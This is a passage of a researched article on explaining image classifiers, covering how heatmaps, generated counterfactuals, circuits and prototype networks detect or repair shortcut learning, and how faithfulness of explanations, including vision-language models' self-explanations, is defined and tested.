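| Dogs: shortcut network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs: normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs: shortcut and normal networks on untagged images | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

When the tag was in the picture, the shortcut networks' maps marked it. But the maps of networks that didn't use the tag often marked it too. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map of a normal network resembled a map of the tag slightly more than the shortcut network's map did. Heat on a tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. (SSIM compares whole pictures, so some of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps.)

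When the tag wasn't in the picture, the maps couldn't mark it. Three of the methods gave fairly different maps for the two kinds of network, but the engineer has only one network and so can't make that comparison. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and no method did so reliably.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut and others didn't. SmoothGrad was the only heatmap method in the study. The table gives the median ratings:

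| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The heatmaps had some effect, since people without a warning gave the shortcut classifier a median rating of 3 instead of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so at least half of them failed to reject a classifier they should have rejected. The median was below 3 only among people who had a warning and saw TCAV scores. TCAV only scores concepts that somebody has already named, so it can help people test for a shortcut they already suspect but is unlikely to alert them to a new one.

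This is compatible with Grad-CAM's success in Colin and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies. People could see the background in every photograph they studied, and most people already know that snow isn't part of a wolf.

*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) proposes a way to score any type of explanation on how well it detects unknown shortcuts, and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. But a person may notice nothing odd about a network even when its explanations contain enough information to distinguish it from another.

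### Testing a suspected shortcut

Someone who already suspects a shortcut can test for it by editing the suspected feature in an image. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, which introduced FastDiME, does this with chest X-rays. The generator adds or removes a pacemaker and is meant to leave everything else unchanged, rather than searching for an image that changes the diagnosis. The researchers then measure how much the classifier's diagnosis changes.

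In one experiment, three networks were trained to detect an enlarged heart. In the training data for the most biased network, every patient with an enlarged heart also had a pacemaker. This network scored 0.98 on test images with the same pattern, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.58 on balanced images. Removing the pacemakers from the images lowered its predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding them raised it by 0.26. For a network trained on balanced data, both averages were close to zero.

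A single edited X-ray would be less informative, because the balanced network's output still changed by an average of 0.12 in absolute value. Some of that change may come from the generator, which may alter signs of disease along with the pacemaker.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced a procedure that uses counterfactuals to find and remove a shortcut. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, using SCE to generate the counterfactual images.

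Suppose a classifier separates auklets from cormorants by whether the background is water or cliff. The procedure takes a training photograph of an auklet and generates a counterfactual that the classifier labels "cormorant", probably an image of the same auklet on a cliff. A teacher, which can be a person or a program, compares the two images and decides whether the change should have altered the label. The bird is still an auklet, so this is a false counterfactual, and the procedure adds it to the training data with the label "auklet". If the bird had turned into a cormorant, the teacher would have accepted the counterfactual as true.

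After doing this for many images, the developers retrain the classifier. The training data now contain auklets on cliffs, so the background is a less reliable guide to the label. They can then generate new counterfactuals from the retrained classifier and repeat the process. The teacher only has to know about birds, and nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance.

Ordinary validation images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcut, so a classifier that uses it will look accurate. Bender and colleagues therefore choose the best version of the classifier by the share of its counterfactuals that the teacher accepts. They measure the final improvement on test images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

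The gain is the share of errors that the repair removes:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% is a gain of 50%. A negative gain means that the repair made the classifier worse.

The table compares SCE with other generators on two tasks. One uses the face photographs with the planted copyright tag. The other uses microscope images of tissue, where the classifier should detect cancer but can use differences between hospitals instead. The first experiment comes from the paper by Bender and colleagues that introduced SCE. The gains for the 2025 experiment are calculated from the accuracies in that paper.

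| Generator | Planted tag, SCE paper | Planted tag, 2025 experiment | Tissue, SCE paper | Tissue, 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 69.6% | 58% | 22.0% | 52% |
| ACE | 37.8% | 58% | 7.0% | 0% |
| FastDiME | 8.3% | 19% | 16.3% | −10% |
| DiME | 3.0% | 22% | −3.8% | −15% |

SCE did best throughout, but its large lead over ACE on the planted tag almost disappeared in the second experiment (79.6% accuracy against 79.4%), so the size of the gains clearly depends on the set-up. The DiME results give a good reason not to judge counterfactuals by flip rate. In the SCE paper, DiME changed the labels of far more tissue images than SCE did, yet training on DiME's images increased errors.

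The teacher in these comparisons was a simulated user with perfect knowledge. In the 2025 experiments, this was usually a second classifier, trained on data without the planted correlation, whose answers counted as correct. Anyone who had such a classifier could use it instead of repairing the first one. The gains therefore measure how useful the counterfactuals are to a teacher who never makes a mistake. They might be much less useful to a doctor looking at ambiguous changes in tissue.

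Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the computer-drawn squares, where the person had to judge whether the square or its background had changed. This improved the classifier, though less than the simulated teacher did. They also tried a teacher that answered at random, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. This control shows that the improvement came from the feedback and that adding generated images wasn't enough by itself.

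Bender and colleagues also compared counterfactual knowledge distillation with methods that need a shortcut label for each image. It did best on four of five datasets. On the fifth, the tissue images, it reached 78.7%, slightly behind the 81.3% of RR-ClArC, which locates the shortcut inside the network and penalises the network for responding to it. Bender and colleagues say their method was at a disadvantage because its competitors received perfect shortcut labels. This is only partly fair, because their method also had privileged information, from a teacher trained on unbiased data. A clearer advantage is that their method still works when every training image follows the shortcut. Methods that give more weight to rare exceptions don't work in that case because there are no exceptions in the data.

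The fifth dataset had a shortcut that nobody had planted. It contains 1,507 microscope images from a test of whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats. The classifier has to tell early follicles from growing ones, which biologists do by looking at the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles are also usually bigger, and the classifier had learned to use size. The repair raised its average accuracy from 65.9% to 83.9%. In the paper's example, the counterfactual for the original classifier changed the size of the follicle, while the one for the repaired classifier changed the inner cells. The counterfactuals should differ in this way if they depend on the classifier.

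### Editing one direction of a representation

SCE's search is too slow for large-scale repair, and it separates its edits by region, which doesn't help when two features occupy the same pixels. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) address both problems with DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders) in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. DiDAE is built around a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad range of data and used as a base for other programs.

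The foundation model represents an image as a list of numbers (768 for CLIP). A dictionary then describes this representation as a combination of directions, each ideally standing for one concept, such as a jet of water. Other researchers had already published the dictionary used for everyday photographs, which has 6,144 directions.

To make a counterfactual, DiDAE changes the amount of one direction and leaves the others alone:

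$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k$$

where $z$ is the representation of the query image, $v_k$ is direction $k$, and $c_k$ is the amount of it in the image. The new amount $c'_k$ is the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images, whichever should push the classifier towards the other label. A generator then decodes $z'$ into an image. It starts from noise that would reproduce the query image if the representation were unchanged, so that the pose and layout mostly stay the same.

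DiDAE generates counterfactuals without gradients or search. On the computer-drawn squares, it produced about 48 per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE. Its speed advantage was much smaller on tissue images, at about 17 times.

To find shortcuts, the software first fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from a few directions. It uses the formula to choose promising edits, decodes them, and runs the real classifier on the results. An edit counts as a verified flip only if the real classifier's label changes and a check with the foundation model shows that the intended direction moved the right way. The software then ranks the directions by their verified flips.

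The last step, checking the predicted flips, matters. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, the formula predicted that a direction automatically named "hertfordshire" would flip 309 labels, ranking it second. Only four of those flips passed the check. For a direction representing jets of water, 92 of 444 predicted flips passed.

In the main example, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish railway freight cars from passenger cars, using ordinary photographs with no planted shortcuts. The top-ranked direction changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. The second, with 40 verified flips, corresponded to rail tracks, and the third to graffiti, which other researchers had already reported as a shortcut for freight cars. The counterfactuals also showed that the tracks feature was specifically a central view down a receding track. Many of these images contained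 no car, but the classifier still labelled them as freight cars.

The first author acted as the teacher and marked the tracks direction as a shortcut. One round of counterfactual knowledge distillation then raised the average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The average weights four groups equally: freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks. The paper reports this as a gain of 21.6%, so the repair removed about a fifth of the errors.

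That figure depends on very few photographs. The original classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Because each group counts for a quarter of the average, correcting that one freight car would raise the average by about 0.9 percentage points, which is more than the whole improvement. The evidence for the shortcut is stronger than the evidence for the repair, since 40 edited images changed the real classifier's label. But Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the edits often rearranged the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so something else in the new scene may have caused some of the label changes.

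The fireboat test gives stronger evidence because the researchers knew which shortcut DiDAE should find. They had created it by keeping only training photographs in which fireboats had water jets and lifeboats didn't. DiDAE ranked the water-jet direction first out of 6,144. The repair mostly helped on images without a jet, where the shortcut had been causing errors. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on those images and from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with a jet.

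DiDAE also requires less human feedback. All the counterfactuals for one direction change roughly the same thing, so the teacher can judge the direction once instead of judging every image. When the researchers judged the directions themselves, the gain on the squares was 80%, about the same as with the simulated teacher. For a blond-hair classifier that had learned to use signs of a person's sex, the gain fell from 33% to 21%. The directions were less cleanly separated there, so one judgement could wrongly admit or discard many images.

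DiDAE's average gain was larger than SCE's on blond hair (36% against 23%) and tissue images (35% against 22%), but smaller on the squares (77% against 91%). DiDAE's tissue result varied a lot between runs, and SCE had only one run on each of the two real datasets.

### Audits of medical classifiers

Doctors can also use generated images to examine a classifier without retraining it. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that look like it. Two were smartphone apps for the public.

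For each photograph, a generator made one version that the classifier labeled benign and another that it labeled malignant. Comparing two generated images is safer than comparing one with the original, because any flaw the generator adds to every image should appear in both. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like melanoma and described any differences in their own words. They examined thousands of images over the whole study.

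For every classifier, the most common difference was the darkness of the spot. Darker spots were usually associated with a "malignant" prediction, which agrees with medical practice. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, brown marks and pinkness. Dermatologists don't commonly use these features to diagnose melanoma. A heatmap would probably have missed most of these differences, since colour and texture can change across the whole picture.

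DeGrave and colleagues checked one of these findings without a generator by shifting the colours of 20,260 real photographs and running the classifiers again. DeepDerm was more likely to classify pinker photographs as benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, was more likely to classify them as malignant. Both results matched those from the generated images. This is good evidence that lighting or camera settings can affect a diagnosis. They couldn't check most of the other features this way, because no software can reliably add, for example, an irregular pattern of pigment without changing anything else.

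Most worryingly, in ordinary photographs, the classifiers consistently associated darker surrounding skin with "malignant", especially one whose training images showed only light skin. The experts could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone itself or to darker lighting, and the generator may have mixed the two. Either response could harm patients with dark skin, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately, but the remedies might differ.

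The audit also can't rank the features by importance. A feature may appear often because the classifier is sensitive to it, because it is common in the photographs, or because dermatologists notice it easily. The dermatologists could report only differences they could see and describe, so they would have missed a pattern that means nothing to a person.

Google researchers developed a similar process, in which experts from several disciplines review generated medical images. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes the output as hypotheses about which visual signals correlate with the task. Most of the dermatologists' findings can reasonably be called hypotheses too, except for the effect of colour, which the experiment on real photographs confirmed.

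## Whether these explanations reflect model reasoning

An explanation can help developers repair a classifier without describing how the classifier works. An image classifier's "reasoning" can only be the computation that leads from the pixels to the label, since the classifier doesn't reason in words. Researchers disagree about how much of that computation an explanation has to capture.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) found no agreed definition of faithfulness in research on language models, only tests with unstated assumptions. Some tests assume that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. Others assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Tests of heatmaps usually assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which is false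 if a network can recognize a bird by either its beak or its crest.

### Predicting the effect of a change

The least demanding view is that an explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts how a stated change to the input will change the output. The best argument for this view is that anyone can check the prediction by running the network. The view also covers what many users want to know, such as whether a diagnosis would stay the same if a hospital's marking were removed from the image.

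Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a formal version with two conditions. The first is agreement. For every change in a stated family, the effect predicted from the explanation, $\hat\Delta$, must be close to the measured effect, $\Delta$:

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the tolerance. The second condition is validity, which requires that training prepared the model for changes of this kind. Otherwise, the measured effect may only show how the model handles strange inputs.

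The earlier example with the beak and the crest shows how much depends on the family of changes. Suppose someone predicts the fall in the auklet's probability by adding up the heat of the hidden parts:

| Hidden part | Measured fall | Predicted from occlusion | Predicted from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Crest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the occlusion map meets the agreement condition for hiding one part, and the SHAP map meets it for hiding both. Neither meets it for all three changes. The impossibility theorems rule out any guarantee for maps such as SHAP's when the changes to a pixel are tiny. Both maps also fail the validity condition if the network never saw grey patches in training. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by hiding random words while training their language model, and developers could likewise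 hide patches while training an image classifier.

A region replacement necessarily agrees with the experiment that produced it, so "faithful by design" is a claim about that one measurement. The replacement becomes a prediction only when someone applies it to a new case, such as a different cormorant's beak in the same cell. The measurement's validity is also doubtful, because the later layers were not trained on feature maps that mix two birds.

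A generated counterfactual is closer to being valid because a realistic image resembles the training data. However, it gives no definite prediction until someone specifies which of the visible changes mattered. If a person concludes that changing the beak was enough to change the classification, they can test this by undoing the other changes. This conclusion can pass the test even if the generator is biased, because changing the beak may be enough even if the generator never shows that changing the water would also have worked.

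### The same outputs from different computations

The main objection to this view is that two networks can give the same outputs and compute them differently. Let $b$ be 1 if a bird has an orange beak and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c$ do the same for the crest. Two small networks compute an auklet score:

$$A = \text{ReLU}(b + c - 1), \qquad B = (b + c - 1) + \text{ReLU}(1 - b - c)$$

| Beak | Crest | Hidden unit in A | Score from A | Hidden unit in B | Score from B |
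|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The hidden unit in network A is active only when both features are present, while the one in network B is active only when both are absent. The two networks' scores match on every input, so any explanation based only on inputs and outputs is the same for both. Identical explanations seem right for someone who wants to know which birds will get the label.

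It is less satisfactory for someone who plans to alter the network. Without its hidden unit, A gives every bird a score of 0, but B still gives 1 to a bird with both features. People can also test only a limited number of images. A third network might match A on every tested scan but contain an extra unit that responds to a hospital's marking absent from those scans. Someone who examined the unit could discover this before a marked scan arrived.

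Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer such inner computations. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, they propose internal variables, derive predictions from them, and test those predictions by altering the network. Many look for circuits, small sets of connected components that carry out a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that studying features one at a time leaves out how the network combines them.

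Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, searched for circuits in two vision transformers. For each class, they took 128 correctly classified photographs and paired each one with a copy in which software had replaced the object with plausible background. They then went through the connections between the network's components, replacing the value each connection carried with its value from the copy. They kept the replacement if it barely affected the class's lead. The connections that still carried their original values at the end formed the circuit.

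In one of the transformers, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough to classify photographs of the class almost perfectly. The strongest competing method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy.

They also found circuits that respond to writing in a picture. CLIP can mislabel an object if someone adds a misleading word to the photograph. Suppressing the effect of the writing within these circuits lowered the success rate of such attacks from 39.1% to 2.8% for large text, while accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect. This is better evidence than a convincing picture of a circuit, because the researchers used the circuits to choose an intervention that worked.

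A circuit lists connections inside the network but doesn't show what information they carry, just as a heatmap marks regions of an image without showing what the model detects there. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as a small number of active features, can supply candidate descriptions of that information. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a feature may have no effect on the output even if the images that activate it most share an obvious theme.

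The search of Żukowska and colleagues can also miss shortcuts. The original and the copy share a background, so connections that carry only background information have the same value in both and drop out of the circuit. They present this as an advantage because it keeps the circuit focused on the object. But if a network recognised auklets entirely by the water, an empty circuit would pass their test. (Randomly chosen circuits did badly in the experiments, so this was probably not the usual case.)

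It is also unclear whether a classifier uses a single computation to recognize each class. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class on different photographs, the circuits had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the connections in both circuits divided by the connections in either. At 0.6, two circuits of 100 connections each share 75. The researchers attribute the differences between circuits to redundancy in the network.

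Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied the problem in a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was 1. They found 85 different circuits that did this perfectly on their own. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps. In the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 working circuits.

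The usual tests of circuits can't identify one description as the model's "real" computation, which weakens the demand that an explanation match it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, but also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts what the network does and helps people control it. This reply is close to the first view, but also covers changes made inside the network.

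### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people shouldn't rely on explanations of opaque models for important decisions, and should instead build models whose computation they can follow. An explanation that matched a model everywhere would be the model, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the user doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin also shows heatmaps for an image of a dog that look essentially the same whether the label being explained is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

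Rudin's first argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual is only a claim that one particular edit changes the label, and this can be exactly true. But it may still leave out too much, which is Rudin's other complaint about explanations.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate, calling a necessary trade-off a myth. A finite dataset usually allows many models of similar accuracy, and if this set of models is large, it probably contains one that people can understand. The best evidence comes from tabular data, where a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors.

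For images, Rudin's main example is ProtoPNet, a network that Rudin helped to develop. It learns a set of prototypes, each taken from a patch of a training photograph, and compares them with every cell of the query image's feature map. If $d$ is the distance between a cell and a prototype, their similarity is

$$s = \log\frac{d + 1}{d + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The similarity is large when the two nearly match and close to zero when they are far apart. The network takes the best match for each prototype and adds up these similarities with learned weights. The explanation shows the matching patches, so it consists of quantities that the network actually used.

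The accuracy gap for such models seems small but hasn't disappeared. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced ProtoPNet, reports a gap to the best networks, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the problem as unresolved. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies networks that first score named concepts, such as "hooked beak", and then compute the label from those scores. Its version came within 2.44% and 3.45% of two kinds of opaque model. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue that the trade-off comes from how people design models and isn't inevitable.

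The 2025 concept study found that a network could classify images accurately even when its "concepts" were 512 random words. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that a unit named "hooked beak" responds to hooked beaks.

Prototypes have the same problem. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added imperceptible noise to photographs of birds. ProtoPNet still classified the birds correctly, but it matched a prototype of a head to a bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than it had given the real head. In a second experiment, they heavily compressed the training photographs of half the species as JPEG files. The trained network then gave much lower similarity scores to uncompressed test photographs than to compressed versions that looked almost the same. It had been using traces of compression as a shortcut, while its explanations showed parts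 of birds.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced all the bird prototypes in a related network, ProtoViT, with patches from photographs of cars. After they retrained the final layer, the best version still classified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before the replacement. One of the altered networks identified a least auklet mainly because its eye resembled a headlight. Developers wouldn't do this in practice, but it shows that a prototype network can be accurate even if its prototypes make no sense to a person.

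Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the quantities in it determine the output as described, and semantically faithful if the descriptions of those quantities are accurate. ProtoPNet's similarity scores are part of its computation, so they are good candidates for causal faithfulness. But the explanation "this looks like that" is semantically unfaithful if the similarity comes from JPEG compression.

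Even the causal part needs testing. *Beyond Patches* (2025) measures how far a prototype model's accuracy falls when its most important concepts are removed. For birds, accuracy fell by 4.9% without a component that extracts sparse concepts and by 55.6% with it. A small fall can also mean that the model relied on other concepts instead, as with the beak and the crest. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify with the same tests as any other explanation.

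### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model's computation and so loses information. They therefore consider it unproductive to keep finding counterexamples and declaring methods unfaithful. They would rather test whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task, or a particular kind of input.

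Madsen and colleagues' definition allows for degrees of faithfulness, since users can choose the tolerance and the family of changes. Its weakness is that an average can hide the cases that matter. Suppose two heatmap methods are each correct for about 90% of a hospital's scans. One fails at random, while the other fails on exactly the scans where the classifier relied on the hospital's marking. They have the same average, but the second is useless for finding the shortcut. Measuring faithfulness separately for marked and unmarked scans would reveal this, but only if somebody thought to separate them.

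A graded score of faithfulness also cannot rely on whether explanations help people, because unfaithful explanations can help too. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would learn to distrust the odd-looking explanations, even though every explanation would be false.

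Some recent work still equates faithfulness with highlighting the right region. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, by rewarding them according to the share of their heatmap that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant region. This may well make the model use better evidence but, like the pointing game, the score would penalise a correct map of a model that relies on the background. Gong and colleagues test their maps separately by deleting and inserting pixels.

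### Models that explain themselves in words

When asked why it gave an answer, a vision-language model usually produces a fluent reason. If it writes the reason after the answer, the text can't have contributed to that answer. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) points out that even when the model writes its reasoning first, the answer depends on both the image and that reasoning, so the model may still use something in the image that the text leaves out.

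Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, test a vision-language model's explanations by editing the evidence they cite. They ask the model a question about an image and then ask for the reason for its answer. A language model picks out the visual features that the reason mentions, and an image editor changes one of them. They then ask the vision-language model the same question about the edited image. The same language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the edit, scoring each 1 or 0. The consistency score is the product of the two.

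On 120 questions about everyday photographs, the average score ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's score fell to 0.555 when a different language model picked out the features and did the judging.

This version assumed that changing a decisive feature should change the output in a predictable way. But an explanation can cite several features that are each sufficient. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it should still answer "car" when the headlights are removed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the headlights as evidence. The test also checks that each edit changed the intended object and left most of the picture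 unchanged.

They applied the new version to 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and the positions of objects. Six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60, and Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest. In one failure, the model gave the same answer and still cited a racket's strings after the editor had turned them into a solid surface. After one edit, Gemini's answers fitted the new image 71% of the time, and its explanations did so 61% of the time. Questions about positions were the hardest, with scores from 0.22 to 0.43. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

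The automatic scores are reasonably reliable. Two people rated the same 100 edits and agreed on 88. When they agreed, the automatic score matched their rating 94% of the time.

The meaning of the scores is less certain. Suppose a model recognises auklets only by the water, but its explanation cites the beak. When the editor changes the beak's colour, the model still answers "auklet" and now cites the crest. The model passes because the crest is visible and supports the answer, although it used neither feature. Now suppose another model relies on the water and correctly cites it. When the editor replaces the water with a cliff, the answer changes to "cormorant". The bird is still an auklet, so the judge should mark the new answer as wrong, and the faithful explanation fails.

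The test therefore measures both faithfulness and general understanding of images. A model may also fail only because it didn't notice the edit. Ding and colleagues treat a pass as showing only that the test found no inconsistency, not as proof that the explanation describes what happened inside the model.
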